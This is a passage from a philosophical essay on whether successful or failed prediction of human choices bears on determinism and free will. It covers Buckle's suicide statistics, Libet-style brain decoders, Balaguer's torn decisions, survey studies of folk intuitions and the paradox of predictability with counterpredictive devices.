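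How much the totals vary can be more informative than the fact that they are fairly steady. If half of the 10,000 people always chose one option and half always chose the other, the total for each option would be exactly 5,000 every time. A total that varied much less than the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses would therefore suggest that something was making individual choices regular. Moritz Drobisch, a German critic of statistical determinism, had more data than Quetelet and could see that many social totals varied widely. Hacking credits German mathematicians of the later nineteenth century with the first tests of whether such variation is greater or smaller than chance would produce.

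Buckle's own evidence does poorly on such a test. His yearly totals for London were 266, 256, 247, 213 and 229, averaging 242. If each death were an independent event with a small probability, the standard deviation would be about the square root of the average, or 16. The standard deviation of Buckle's totals is about 21. Five years are too few for the difference to mean much, but the totals were no steadier than would be expected from independent events.

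Buckle could still argue that the underlying chances stayed roughly the same because social conditions did. This is plausible, and it was the part of the argument that mattered most to Quetelet and Farr, who wanted to improve those conditions. It shows that society influences how likely people are to do something, but each person's choice could still be either determined or open.

### Influences that accumulate

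Sapolsky bases his case on influences that accumulate across the sciences, and does not claim that any single regularity proves it. What the brain did a second ago depends on the hormones of that morning, which depend on the stress of recent months, and so on back through adolescence, childhood, the womb, genes and culture. Each science alone leaves some room for a free choice, but Sapolsky thinks the combination rules it out.

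Whether the influences together account for all of the variation in a behaviour has to be tested, because their separate contributions cannot always be added up. In a simple additive model, ten unrelated influences that each accounted for 3 per cent of the variation would together account for 30 per cent. Real influences are usually related. Poverty and childhood adversity often go together, for example, so someone who already knows about the first learns less from the second. Influences can also interact, and may then account for more together than the sum of their separate contributions.

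The closest thing to such a test was the Fragile Families Challenge, in which thousands of facts about each family accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in any outcome. Sapolsky could fairly object that most of those outcomes were not choices and that the data included no brain recordings. But the challenge shows that forecasters can have data on a very large number of influences and still not come close to certainty.

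Schurger, Roskies and Maoz answer Sapolsky in much this way. They accept that our past constrains what we do, and think it would be strange if early life had no effect on later life. They ask how much constraint is enough to deprive us of free will, and reply that the low predictability in Sapolsky's statistics leaves "plenty of room" for it. This reply to the statistics is right, but low predictability is not evidence that anything is undetermined, since the unexplained variation may have causes that nobody has measured.

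Sapolsky has a better argument, which doesn't depend on accurate prediction. He argues that every event in the brain has physical causes, that those causes have causes of their own, and that the chain never begins with the person. This leads to determinism only if physical causes always fix their effects and never merely make them likely. Statistics about childhood adversity can't show this, because they describe only what adversity makes more likely.

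### From some choices to all

The third premise generalises from choices people have predicted to choices they have not. In *Essay on Determinism and Free Will* (1873), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell gave a reason to distrust this step. He called a system stable if a tiny change in its present state makes only a tiny change later, and unstable if a tiny change now can soon make a large one. Following the physicist Balfour Stewart, he observed that determinists draw their arguments from stable systems. Astronomy is the obvious example, and Laplace, Kant and Quetelet all took it as their model.

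Maxwell thought that human life is mostly stable but has what he called singular points, at which an influence too small for anyone to notice can have great consequences. He compared them to a watershed, where the slightest deviation decides which of two valleys we go down. Between these points, it is often possible to predict what crowds will do, and what people of settled character will do in matters where their character is settled. So if Maxwell is right, a long record of successful predictions may come almost entirely from the stretches between singular points, and may be little evidence of what happens at them.

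The evidence for the first premise is selective in this way. Hume's examples are choices where all the reasons favor one option, and the brain experiments mostly use choices where the person has no reason to pick either option. Neither kind resembles a decision about which of two careers to pursue or whether to leave a marriage, where someone has strong reasons for both options and may spend months weighing them.

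Some defenders of free will hold that it requires only a few choices to be undetermined. As Fischborn explains, the philosopher Robert Kane requires this only of "self-forming actions", the choices through which people shape their own characters. On his view, later actions that result from that character can be free even if they are determined. Kane could therefore agree that Hume's honest friend was certain not to stab Hume.

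The best defence of the third premise is that science often generalises from convenient cases. Newton's laws hold for cannonballs as well as planets, and biologists who understand squid nerve cells expect human ones to work similarly. It would be odd if the brain followed one set of principles when choosing a button and another when choosing a career. Fischborn adds that if more and more kinds of choice turned out to be determined, it would be natural to ask libertarians for evidence that their special class of choices exists.

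This defence would be persuasive if the successful predictions had come from a theory that also covered difficult choices. Newton's laws imply how a cannonball will move, and people could check that it does. But we can't infer from a friend's honesty whether they will change careers, or apply a decoder trained on button presses to a decision about whether to marry. The same principles may well govern both easy and difficult choices, but they could make one option nearly certain when the reasons strongly favour it and still leave a real chance of either when the reasons are balanced. Similarly, noise in a psychological model has much more effect when two options have similar values.

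According to *An Inchoate Universe* (2018), a paper on William James's views, James objected to an even more basic generalisation, from past events to future ones. He argued that the two are different in kind, so determinists cannot legitimately extrapolate from one to the other. Taken strictly, this objection would also count against predicting eclipses. It is more useful as a reminder that a record of successes supports expectations about similar cases, but less so as the cases become less similar.

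### Arguing from failed predictions

People also use the failure of prediction to argue against determinism. They reason that if choices were determined, someone could predict them, and since nobody can do so reliably, choices are not determined.

The first step of this argument is false if "someone" means a real forecaster, as the doubling map shows. It is true if "someone" means an ideal observer outside the world, but nobody has evidence that such an observer would fail.

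Fischborn reports a related point from Roskies about levels of description. Neuroscientists might one day conclude that brains behave indeterministically, in the sense that the same measured brain state leads to different results. Because of chaos, this would be compatible with determinism in fundamental physics. Hume used the example of the watch to make the same point.

Maxwell said in his essay that unstable conditions make prediction impossible if our knowledge of the present is only approximate. He hoped that studying instability might remove a "prejudice in favour of determinism" that comes from assuming that all future physics will resemble the physics of the past. Removing that prejudice would not refute determinism, so his conclusion was more careful than the argument from unpredictability to free will that is sometimes read into the essay.

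A determinist who uses Hume's reply to explain every failed prediction cannot also count successful predictions as evidence for determinism, because a success can make determinism more likely only if a failure would have made it less likely. Buckle, for example, wrote that if he failed to predict what someone would do, he would blame his own ignorance of the person or the circumstances, never the freedom of the person's will.

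A predictor's success and its failure need not be equally strong evidence about determinism. Suppose someone who is undecided about determinism thinks that a new predictor has a 30 per cent chance of working well if choices are determined and a 20 per cent chance if they are not. If it works, their confidence in determinism should rise from 50 to 60 per cent. If it doesn't, their confidence should fall only to about 47 per cent, because they expected it to fail either way. Poor prediction can therefore count slightly against determinism without coming close to refuting it. How much it counts depends on the quality of the predictor's data and model, which for human choices have never been good enough to make failure surprising.

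### What accurate prediction does count against

Successful prediction can't establish determinism, but it is strong evidence against some other views, such as the view that choices are unconnected with the past. If they were unconnected, a forecaster who used only earlier information could do no better than guess. With two equally likely options, the probability of guessing at least 600 out of 1,000 choices correctly is less than one in a billion. A well-run experiment with 600 correct predictions out of 1,000 is therefore almost conclusive evidence of some connection, though possibly a weak one.

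High accuracy is also evidence against the view that whenever we choose, we are about as likely to do one thing as the other. The feeling that a choice is open may make this view attractive, because we can usually imagine taking either option. But someone who brushes their teeth every night can imagine going to bed without doing so, and a friend who predicts that they will brush them is right nearly every time. If each option had a probability of one half, the probability of 100 correct predictions in a row would be less than one in 10^30.

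Few philosophers who believe in undetermined choices hold either of these views. Kane accepts that a person's settled character can determine many of their actions, so on his theory we should expect accurate predictions of those actions.

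## Whether brain science could show that particular choices are determined

Kane's theory allows many choices to be determined, provided that a few are not. Evidence about particular choices could therefore threaten it even if nobody knew whether the universe was deterministic, which seems to be a question for physics. A brain scan can't show whether a radium atom had to decay when it did. But someone who worries that they could never have chosen differently may only want to know whether something in their brain fixed the choice, and that sounds like a question for neuroscience.

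### Rules that link brain activity to choices

Fischborn describes two claims that are weaker than determinism but might matter just as much. The first, a statement of local determination, is that whenever brain activity of type B occurs in anyone, that person will decide to press a given button. The second is that every choice is preceded by a brain event of some type that is always followed by that choice. Both claims could be true even if determinism were false because, for example, radium atoms decay by chance.

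Neither would trouble compatibilists, but both conflict with theories on which free will requires undetermined choices. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm held that people act freely only if they could have chosen otherwise. Suppose a murderer would not have shot if he had chosen not to. Chisholm argued that this doesn't show he could have refrained from shooting, because he may have been unable to choose otherwise. He would have been unable to if a brain event outside his control had occurred and such events are always followed by a decision to shoot. Each rule of this kind that neuroscientists found would leave fewer choices that could be free in Chisholm's sense.

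A single rule would weaken Kane's theory less, since it would show only that a choice was not self-forming. But if every choice followed a rule, there would be no self-forming choices, and nobody would be free in Kane's sense either.

To support such a rule, researchers would have to show that the decision always follows the pattern, not just that the pattern always precedes the decision. Fischborn suggests producing the pattern artificially and seeing whether the decision follows. So far researchers have no pattern worth testing this way, because the early patterns in the button experiment are followed by the expected choice only about 60 per cent of the time.

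Fischborn also describes a study in which Salvaris and Haggard (2014) used scalp recordings to predict, in real time, whether people would follow an instruction. Accuracy was about 75 per cent when people could choose whether to follow it and 82 per cent when they had to. Salvaris and Haggard suggested that free actions are less predictable because people could have done otherwise. The gap would also appear, however, if free choices were determined but produced brain signals that are harder to read.

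### Why there may be no such rules

Roskies and Nahmias (2016) agree in *“Local determination”, even if we could find it* that the experiments so far establish no rule of this kind, and they doubt that neuroscience will ever find rules that should trouble anyone who believes in free will.

Different patterns of brain activity can amount to the same decision. Two people who decide to accept the same job probably don't have the same neurons firing, and one person's brain may handle similar decisions differently from year to year. A rule that anyone with a certain pattern of brain activity will make a certain decision would have to specify what counts as the same pattern in two different brains. Any reliable laws about decisions might therefore link psychological states, such as wants and beliefs, rather than patterns of neurons. Similarly, the laws of colliding billiard balls hold whichever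 molecules make up the balls.

Thinking may also extend beyond the brain. Someone writing a long paper can't keep every sentence in mind, so they choose the next words partly by looking at the text on the screen. On some theories, that text is part of their thinking and not just an influence on it, so brain activity alone can't determine what they write. These theories are controversial, but even if the text is only an outside influence, the state of the writer's brain before they looked at it would not determine the next word.

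More generally, the state of a region can determine what happens there later only if nothing relevant comes in from outside, and a brain constantly receives signals from the eyes, the ears and the rest of the body. A rule linking a brain pattern to a choice might still hold if the choice followed too quickly for any such signal to make a difference. But then the pattern may already be part of the decision. Roskies and Nahmias describe a driver who accelerates at a yellow light and can no longer stop when it turns red. Being unable to stop by then doesn't show that the decision to drive on wasn't free.

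They also point out that rules are most plausible for small groups of neurons, which are too simple to make complex choices. Researchers might find that neuron D always fires after neurons A, B and C, but a handful of neurons can't contain anything like a decision about a job. Each neuron connects to about 10,000 others on average, so any system large enough to make that decision can be influenced from a huge number of places. Its exact state will probably never recur, and if the brain is chaotic, two nearly identical states could lead to different decisions.

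Finally, even if D fired after A, B and C in every observed case, that would not show that a law required it to. Physicists also infer laws from observed regularities, but the objection is stronger in neuroscience because brains vary so much and no well-confirmed theory implies that a pattern of activity must lead to a particular choice.

### Whether local determination would threaten free will

Roskies and Nahmias argue that even if such rules existed, the main arguments that free will is incompatible with determinism would not apply to them. One of these, the Consequence Argument, starts from the premise that nobody has any choice about the distant past or the laws of nature. If determinism is true, these together entail everything we do, so it seems that we have no choice about our actions either. The premise is much less convincing if we replace the distant past with the state of someone's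 brain a few seconds ago. For example, a volunteer in the button experiment chose to take part, and that choice helped produce the brain activity that preceded the press.

The philosopher László Bernáth disagrees in *Why Libet-Style Experiments Cannot Refute All Forms of Libertarianism*, which argues that libertarians have good reasons to consider local determination incompatible with free will. One possible reason concerns the volunteer's earlier choices. If an earlier brain event fixes every choice, then one fixed the volunteer's decision to take part, another fixed the choice that led to that decision, and so on back to the volunteer's first choice, which no previous choice had influenced. Chance events may have affected the volunteer's life, but the volunteer could never have chosen differently given what had just happened in their brain. Anyone who rejects determinism because it removes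 the ability to choose otherwise should find this equally worrying.

The argument depends on the claim that every choice falls under a rule. If only button presses did, the volunteer's history might still include undetermined choices, as Kane's theory requires. Roskies and Nahmias add that if self-forming choices are rare, finding rules for some other choices should hardly reduce anyone's confidence that self-forming choices exist.

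### Fischborn's reply

Fischborn (2017), in *Neuroscience and the possibility of locally determined choices*, replies that he never meant to suggest that such rules were likely. He claims that neuroscience could support such a rule if it were true, just as physics could show that time travel is possible if it is. He thinks this is not trivial, because sociology, for example, could not do the same. He does not argue that free will requires undetermined choices, and claims only that if it does, neuroscience could undermine it.

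Fischborn had answered the objections in more detail in an online exchange in 2015. He points out that we know how complex the brain is partly because of neuroscience. If this knowledge makes rules about choices unlikely, then neuroscience is evidently relevant to whether there are such rules. Chaos is compatible with determinism, so he regards it mainly as an obstacle to finding out whether choices are determined. He adds that if thinking extends beyond the brain, neuroscience might have to be combined with other sciences.

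He also thinks a rule need not identify the same decision in every brain. Suppose activity N1 is always followed by activity N2, and in John's brain, this month, N2 amounts to a decision to accept a job. If N1 occurs in John this month, he will decide to accept, even though N2 might amount to a different decision in someone else. This answers the point about different patterns well, because John's inability to choose otherwise doesn't depend on what happens in anyone else.

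Roskies replied in the same exchange that Fischborn had weakened his claim too much. Findings about the brain are, trivially, relevant to understanding it, but this doesn't mean neuroscience could provide convincing evidence of local determination.

The difficulty is finding a pattern that is neither too broad nor too narrow. A broad pattern will recur often, but it will include brain states that differ in ways that could affect the choice, so exceptions are likely. A narrower pattern may have no exceptions, but it will occur less often. At the extreme, the pattern is an exact brain state that never recurs, so nobody could test a rule about it. Even ruling out exceptions more frequent than one in a thousand would take about 3,000 cases. Researchers might collect that many for button presses, but hardly for career decisions.

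### Balaguer's hypothesis about torn decisions

Balaguer (2009), in *Why there are no good arguments for any interesting version of determinism*, asks which choices would have to be undetermined for people to have libertarian free will. He focuses on torn decisions, in which someone has reasons for two or more options, has no conscious belief about which is best, and chooses without resolving the conflict. For example, someone might still be torn about an exciting job in an unattractive city when the deadline to answer arrives. Most torn decisions are less important, such as what to order for dinner.

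Balaguer hypothesizes that some torn decisions are wholly undetermined at the moment of choice. In such a decision, given the complete state of the world and all the laws of nature, the tied options have roughly even chances, and nothing else significantly influences which one the person chooses. It may still be determined that someone will buy a drink now, and that it will be either cola or root beer, as long as the choice between the two is open. The hypothesis also allows for torn decisions that are partly determined. For instance, an unconscious preference might give cola a 70 per cent chance.

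Many philosophers think that an undetermined choice would merely be random, and so no freer than a determined one. Balaguer argues elsewhere that a torn decision undetermined in this way would be free, but the hypothesis is a claim about chances and can be assessed separately.

Several kinds of determinism would refute Balaguer's hypothesis. He begins with universal determinism, then narrows the claim to events above the microscopic scale, to events in neurons, and finally to torn decisions alone. Each narrower claim also has a virtual version, in which outcomes are almost certain rather than fully determined. Even virtual determinism about torn decisions would refute the hypothesis, because two options can't have roughly even chances if one of them is almost certain. Balaguer argues that we have no good reason to believe any of these claims, and no good reason to believe his hypothesis either.

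The philosopher Ted Honderich argued that ordinary experience supports determinism. "No spoon has mysteriously levitated at breakfast," he wrote, and he said he had never known any event to lack an explanation. Balaguer replies that Honderich assumes what he needs to prove. We often encounter events without knowing whether anything determined them, such as a coin landing heads, or only one of two children exposed to chickenpox falling ill. A determinist can say that hidden causes might have determined such events, but needs evidence that they did.

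Balaguer is too sceptical about coins, given the experiments with controlled tosses, but his reply is right about choices. Honderich left choices out of his evidence because they were the matter in dispute, so his argument generalizes from objects such as spoons to decisions without showing that the two are alike in this respect.

Balaguer also considers an argument from physics. In quantum mechanics a system can be in a superposition, a combination of states that would normally exclude each other. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the brain is so warm and wet that any superposition involving whole neurons would break down within about 10^-13 seconds, while neurons need at least 10^-3 seconds to do anything. Some people concluded that quantum chance can't affect decisions. Balaguer answers that a chance event in a single molecule, without any superposition of a whole neuron, could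 affect whether a neuron fires and so affect the decision. He doesn't claim that this happens, only that Tegmark's calculation doesn't rule it out. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung told him that the question of whether processes such as the firing of neurons are truly random belongs more to physics than to neuroscience.

### What a decoder could show about torn decisions

Neuroscience could nevertheless test part of Balaguer's hypothesis. Suppose that people make many torn decisions between two options, and that a share f of these decisions are wholly undetermined, with exactly even chances. A decoder that uses only data from before a decision can't do better than the complete prior state allows, so it will be right about half the time on these decisions. On the others, it could at best be right every time. Its overall accuracy A therefore can't exceed 0.5f + (1 − f), which means that

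f ≤ 2(1 − A).

The table shows what follows if the decoder's accuracy in the long run is 60, 80 or 99 per cent.

| Accuracy on torn decisions | Largest possible share that are wholly undetermined | Smallest possible average chance of the likelier option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 80% | 60% |
| 80% | 40% | 80% |
| 99% | 2% | 99% |

Predicting torn decisions with 60 per cent accuracy would show that some of them are not wholly undetermined. Up to four in five could still be wholly undetermined, but it is also possible that none are, because every torn decision might lean 60 to 40 towards one option.

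At 80 per cent accuracy, most torn decisions would have to be at least partly determined, and at 99 per cent the great majority would be virtually determined. Balaguer's hypothesis is only about some torn decisions, so it could still be true of the remaining 2 per cent. But he also finds it plausible that if some torn decisions are wholly undetermined, many are, and a decoder with 99 per cent accuracy would rule out many being wholly undetermined. Counting chances of up to 55 to 45 as "roughly even" raises the limits only slightly, to 89, 44 and 2 per cent.

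Poor accuracy would not support the hypothesis, since the decoder might lack the relevant information. A successful prediction also doesn't have to come from a brain scan. If someone's past choices predicted their torn decisions with 64 per cent accuracy, at most 72 per cent of those decisions could be wholly undetermined.

The timing of the data matters because Balaguer thinks that decisions take time and that the undetermined event has to be part of the decision rather than precede it. He accepts that a decision may have no exact starting point. A decoder that was 99 per cent accurate a tenth of a second before the reported decision might be detecting the result of a chance event that had already happened. The same accuracy ten seconds before the decision would be much stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

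### Why button presses may not count

The button experiments do not test Balaguer's hypothesis directly, because their volunteers had no reason to prefer either button. Balaguer suggests calling such choices Buridan's-ass decisions, after the donkey that starves between two identical piles of hay. In a torn decision, the person has different reasons for each option, such as a better salary in one city and old friends in another. Roskies and Nahmias similarly describe pressing a button as "picking" rather than "choosing". The experiment with charities gives some reason to think this difference matters.

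The difference matters more for some libertarians than for others. Bernáth argues that those who see no important difference between kinds of conscious decision are the most vulnerable to the button experiments. Those who restrict free will to special decisions can dismiss the button results. A modified experiment could still refute their theory if the restriction is moderate, but some restrict free decisions so severely that no proper test is possible. Bernáth thinks these experiments can't refute libertarians who locate the crucial chance events somewhere other than in decisions about actions.

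A decoder for torn decisions would be hard to build because it needs many examples, and someone who had to choose between the same two jobs 50 times would probably stop feeling torn. Researchers could instead use a long series of small decisions, such as what to eat, and ask after each one whether the person had felt torn. They would then have to assume that people torn over dinner decide in much the same way as people torn over a job.

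### Open at one level and fixed at another

A choice can be determined by the physical state of the world but not by the person's psychological state. Suppose Anna is torn about whether to accept a job, and four exact physical states of the world would each count as her being torn. States 1 and 2 always lead to her accepting the job, and states 3 and 4 always lead to her declining it. The exact physical state then determines her choice, but being torn is compatible with either, so no psychological theory could predict which one she will make.

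A choice can also be fixed when the physical details are not. Suppose that Anna badly wants the job and that her present state can develop, by chance, into either of two later states. If both count as accepting the job, she will accept it either way. Fischborn reports that Roskies accepted in 2006 that neuroscience might show the brain to be effectively deterministic, whether or not the universe is. However, she argued that determinism at the level of fundamental physics is what matters in the traditional debate about free will.

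That seems wrong for theories like Chisholm's. His theory requires that Anna could have made a different choice. If her brain fixed her decision, she could not have, even if the details of her brain activity were undetermined or chance events were happening in distant stars.

The philosopher Christian List uses the difference between levels to defend free will. He argues that people's options belong to the psychological level, so Anna can have more than one option even if physics is deterministic. This gives a clear sense in which she could do otherwise, but it will not satisfy Chisholm or Balaguer, who want the choice to be open given everything that is true beforehand. In the example where physics is deterministic, Anna might be in state 1, and then her choice is not open in their sense, because from that state she always accepts.

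### What people think perfect prediction would mean

Surveys can show whether people think predictable choices could be free, though not whether choices are determined. In *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (2014), Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter describe three experiments with stories like that of Jill and her brain-imaging cap. Most participants thought that perfect prediction was compatible with free will, unless the scientists could also manipulate the person's behaviour. The results were similar when the story emphasised that minds are physical, and when mind readers made the predictions instead of neuroscientists. In *Obama's BRAIN and Free Will*, Nahmias reports that most of the minority who thought the technology impossible mentioned ethics, cost or the complexity of the brain, rather than a soul that scanners would not detect.

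In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson analysed the answers of 122 students to a version in which the neuroscientists predict how Jill will vote. Of these, 91 per cent agreed that she voted for Governor of her own free will, and 90 per cent that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12 per cent agreed that people would lack free will if the technology existed.

In *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017) questioned whether participants had accepted the story. They suspected that people assume free choices are undetermined and read this assumption into what they are told. In their first experiment, 94 per cent of those who read about prediction said Jill voted freely. The researchers also asked whether she could have voted for someone else. In a later experiment with new participants, Jill pressed a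 button with her left hand, and 97 per cent said she chose freely. The table shows how many of those who considered her free also thought she could have done otherwise.

| Could Jill have done otherwise? | Voting | Pressing a button |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the predictive brain activity occurred | 69% | 24% |
| When she became aware of what she was going to do | 81% | 51% |
| By changing her mind at that point | 84% | 62% |

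Rose and colleagues think these answers contradict the story, because 100 per cent accurate prediction from earlier brain activity implies that Jill could not have done otherwise. If so, the high percentages for free will don't show that people consider free will compatible with perfect prediction, since many of them did not imagine the prediction as perfect.

The participants may be less confused than this suggests. A perfect record is compatible with a small chance of failure, so someone can believe that the neuroscientists were right every time and also that Jill could have surprised them. "Could have" is also ambiguous. A participant may have meant only that nobody would have stopped Jill from voting for another candidate if she had wanted to.

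Another of their experiments partly addresses this ambiguity. Participants rated their agreement with the claim that someone with the same brain activity as Jill could still decide to use the right hand. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral, the average was 5.2 when the scientists only predicted her choice and 3.1 when they controlled it. This is better evidence that many participants did not think the brain activity fixed the choice.

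In their last experiment, Rose and colleagues asked participants to imagine that the universe was recreated exactly as it had been just before Jill decided, and to estimate how likely she was to press with her right hand this time. Of those who read about prediction, 69 per cent gave a figure above 0 and below 100 per cent, which suggests that they considered the choice undetermined. But 48 per cent of those who read that the scientists had altered her brain activity to make her press with her left hand also gave such a figure. Some in this second group may have wondered whether the scientists would succeed again, so the figures don't cleanly measure belief in undetermined choices.

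## Predictions that are told to the person predicted

The neuroscientists in these stories keep their predictions to themselves. If they told Jill that she was about to press with her left hand, she could press with her right hand to prove them wrong. Some philosophers have argued that this ability makes people unpredictable in principle, and a few have argued that it shows determinism is false.

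The argument also applies to a simple device. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács describes a box with a red bulb and a blue bulb, one of which will light at noon. A superintelligent computer has to predict which one. The universe is deterministic, and the computer has every law of nature, a complete description of the box and all the computing power it needs. But it has to announce its prediction at 11:59 by pressing a red or a blue button, and a simple circuit in the box then lights the bulb of the other colour.

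A counterpredictive device is a machine or person set to do the opposite of whatever it is told it will do. Laplace's intelligence should be able to predict everything in a deterministic world, yet it is easy to build a machine that makes any prediction it is told about its own behavior wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

### Forecasts that can and can't come true

If 0 stands for red, 1 for blue, and f(P) for what the box does when told P, then f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0. An announced prediction P is correct only if f(P) = P, which mathematicians call a fixed point of f. This f has no fixed point, so every prediction announced to the box is wrong, however much the predictor knows.

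Other functions do have fixed points. A box wired to light whichever bulb the predictor names has f(P) = P, so every announcement is correct, even one chosen by tossing a coin. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael gives the everyday example of an influential analyst whose favourable forecast drives up the price of a share. A correct forecast of this kind may show only that people listened to it.

Public forecasts can come true even when people react against them. Suppose that some of a candidate's supporters stay at home if the polls show a comfortable lead, so that the candidate's share of the vote is

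v = 0.7 − 0.4p,

where p is the share that a forecaster publishes. If the forecaster publishes 0.7, the candidate gets 0.42. If they publish 0.42 instead, the candidate gets about 0.53. But if they publish 0.5, the candidate gets 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, and the forecast is exactly right. The forecaster could find this figure by solving p = 0.7 − 0.4p, or by correcting the forecast repeatedly before publishing anything, since the corrections run 0.7, 0.42, 0.53, 0.49, 0.51 and settle on 0.5.

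In 1954 Herbert Simon, and Emile Grunberg with Franco Modigliani, showed more generally that at least one forecast is correct if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast and both lie between 0 and 1. On a graph of the outcome against the forecast, the curve can't start below the diagonal line v = p or end above it, so it must meet the line somewhere. At that point, the forecast equals the outcome.

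The result doesn't apply to the box, because the box has no outcome between red and blue. It might not apply to an election either. If a candidate gets 55 per cent of the vote whenever the published forecast is below 50 per cent, and 45 per cent otherwise, the vote skips the values in between and every published forecast is wrong. Even where the result applies, it shows only that a correct forecast exists. To find it, the forecaster has to know how voters will react.

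A person can also defy a prediction given as a probability. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who defies any prediction he is shown. If someone tells him that he will probably not do something, he does it. A machine predicts Bob with 99 per cent accuracy as long as he doesn't see its predictions, and researchers then ask it what he will do if he does see one. If the prediction he sees gives one option a higher probability, he will choose the other. This is consistent with the 99 per cent figure, which covers only predictions that Bob doesn't see.

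### From Popper to the book of life

The modern debate began with Karl Popper, who argued in 1950 that even classical physics is indeterministic. His arguments concern a predictor that is a physical machine in the world it predicts. One is that the machine can't fully describe its own activity of describing. Another is that it can't contain enough information about itself to predict accurately.

In a third argument, Popper used Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic leaves some questions undecided, including whether the system itself is consistent. He argued that if someone will later ask the machine such a question about itself, it can't predict now whether it will be able to answer. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that a better machine could refuse mathematical questions and print an error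 message, and could predict that it would do so.

In 1960 Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, argued instead that even a mechanical brain leaves room for freedom, which made him a compatibilist. Suppose your brain works like clockwork, and a scientist calculates that you will choose tea. Believing this would change your brain, and the calculation was about your brain without that belief. MacKay inferred that your choice is "logically indeterminate" until you make it, because no prediction exists that you would be correct to accept whatever you thought of it.

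Rummens and Cuypers object that MacKay was too strict in requiring a true prediction to stay true whether or not the person hears and believes it. The prediction that a woman's friends will surprise her tonight can be true, even though telling her would make it false. The evening's events aren't indeterminate just because she can't correctly believe the prediction.

In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. In his argument, the person choosing has the same data and powers of calculation as the predictor, so she can work out the prediction without being told it and do the opposite.

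David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed that both the predictor and the chooser could finish calculating. To predict the choice, the predictor has to work out the chooser's calculation, while the chooser has to reproduce the predictor's. The more work either does, the more the other has to do, so there may be no amount of time that is enough for both. If only the predictor has enough time, the prediction can succeed, and if only the chooser does, the predictor fails for lack of time rather than because of any essential feature of human behaviour.

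This is a good reply to Scriven's argument but not to the example of the box. Rummens and Cuypers point out that the speed of calculation doesn't matter when the announcement has a fixed deadline. Once the predictor has pressed a button at 11:59, the box has a whole minute to react.

They also found a mistake in Scriven's argument that matters more for determinism. Scriven thought the predictor's information must imply either a false prediction or none at all. But suppose the predictor presses red by default whenever it can't find an answer that will turn out right. Its information then implies that the blue bulb will light at noon. Even the predictor can work this out, but it can't report it by pressing the blue button, because then the red bulb would light.

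Alvin Goldman defended determinism in 1968 with the idea of a "book of life", a complete and correct account of everything a person will ever do. He argued that in some deterministic worlds a person could read their own book without making any of it false, because they would still fulfil each prediction after reading it. Determinism doesn't guarantee that such a book exists, and Rummens and Cuypers call it a "quirky exception". If you defied every book that anyone wrote about you, that would show only that your world contained no book about you that you could read without making it false.

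### Predictors inside and outside the world

Rummens and Cuypers explain the paradox by comparing an embedded predictor with one outside the universe. Let U₀ be the state of the universe at the start. If determinism is true, U₀ fixes both the embedded predictor's announcement P and the later action A:

P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀).

An outside observer's prediction, P*, isn't an event in the universe, so the requirement that it be correct, P* = A, just sets its value and can always be met. For the embedded predictor, the requirement P = A adds a third equation but no new unknown, because U₀ has already fixed both P and A. P and A may be equal, but determinism doesn't guarantee it, and with the box they never are.

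Most embedded predictions avoid this problem because they hardly affect what they predict. Gravity connects an astronomer's computer to Jupiter, but the calculation's effect on the planet's orbit is far too small to matter. A prediction about a person can have a much larger effect on what they do if they read it.

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers argued in 2023 that moving the predictor outside the universe doesn't solve the problem. Takács explains that, for Gijsbers, the problem depends on whether something inside the universe could run the predictor's method of calculation. If the box could run it, it could work out the prediction without hearing it and then do the opposite. Gijsbers connects this with Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program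 that used the first to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite.

In *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, Syrakos (2023) objects that Turing's proof concerns whether a program will ever do something, with no time limit. To find out what a program will have done after a million steps, you can run it for a million steps. The box has to light a bulb at noon, so the question of what it will do has a time limit.

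The objection seems right, and Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven helps to show why. To copy the outside prediction, the box would have to calculate what it will do at noon, which depends on that same calculation. If noon came before it finished, its circuits would still do something, and an outside predictor with more time could work out what. Gijsbers's argument gives a reason to doubt that any single method can answer every question about every machine, but it doesn't show that a determined event at a particular time is unpredictable from outside.

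### Whether the paradox needs a deeper explanation

Ismael uses the term "natural oracle" for a predictor inside the world that knows enough to predict everything. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) argues that determinism doesn't make natural oracles possible. In Newton's physics, no list of past events determines the future unless we add that the list is complete, because an unlisted object could exert a force that changes the result. A predictor inside the world could collect facts forever without learning that its list was complete.

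In relativity, the difficulty is distance. As with Mary and the bright star, what happens to the box at noon can depend on anything within a light-minute (about 18 million kilometres) of it at 11:59. Light from most of that region hasn't yet reached the predictor. Ismael thinks this is more than a gap in the predictor's knowledge, because in relativity there is no objective sense in which those distant events have already happened when the predictor announces its answer.

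These are real limits on embedded predictors, but they don't explain why announcements to the box fail. Dorst points out in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that the predictor doesn't have to know that its information is complete, because it could guess and be right. It also doesn't need exact measurements, because someone could build a box that works the same way despite small disturbances. A predictor that happened to have all the right information would still be wrong about what the box does if it had to announce its answer to the box.

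Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think we need not deny that natural oracles are possible. They compare the paradox to someone saying both that they correctly predict you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow and that you will choose not to because you heard the prediction. This is incoherent, and we don't need physics to explain why. Garrett and Joaquin also describe a version without determinism, in which a being receives information from the future instead of calculating anything, and tells the box what the box will do. This being can't be right either, which is strong evidence that the paradox doesn't come from determinism.

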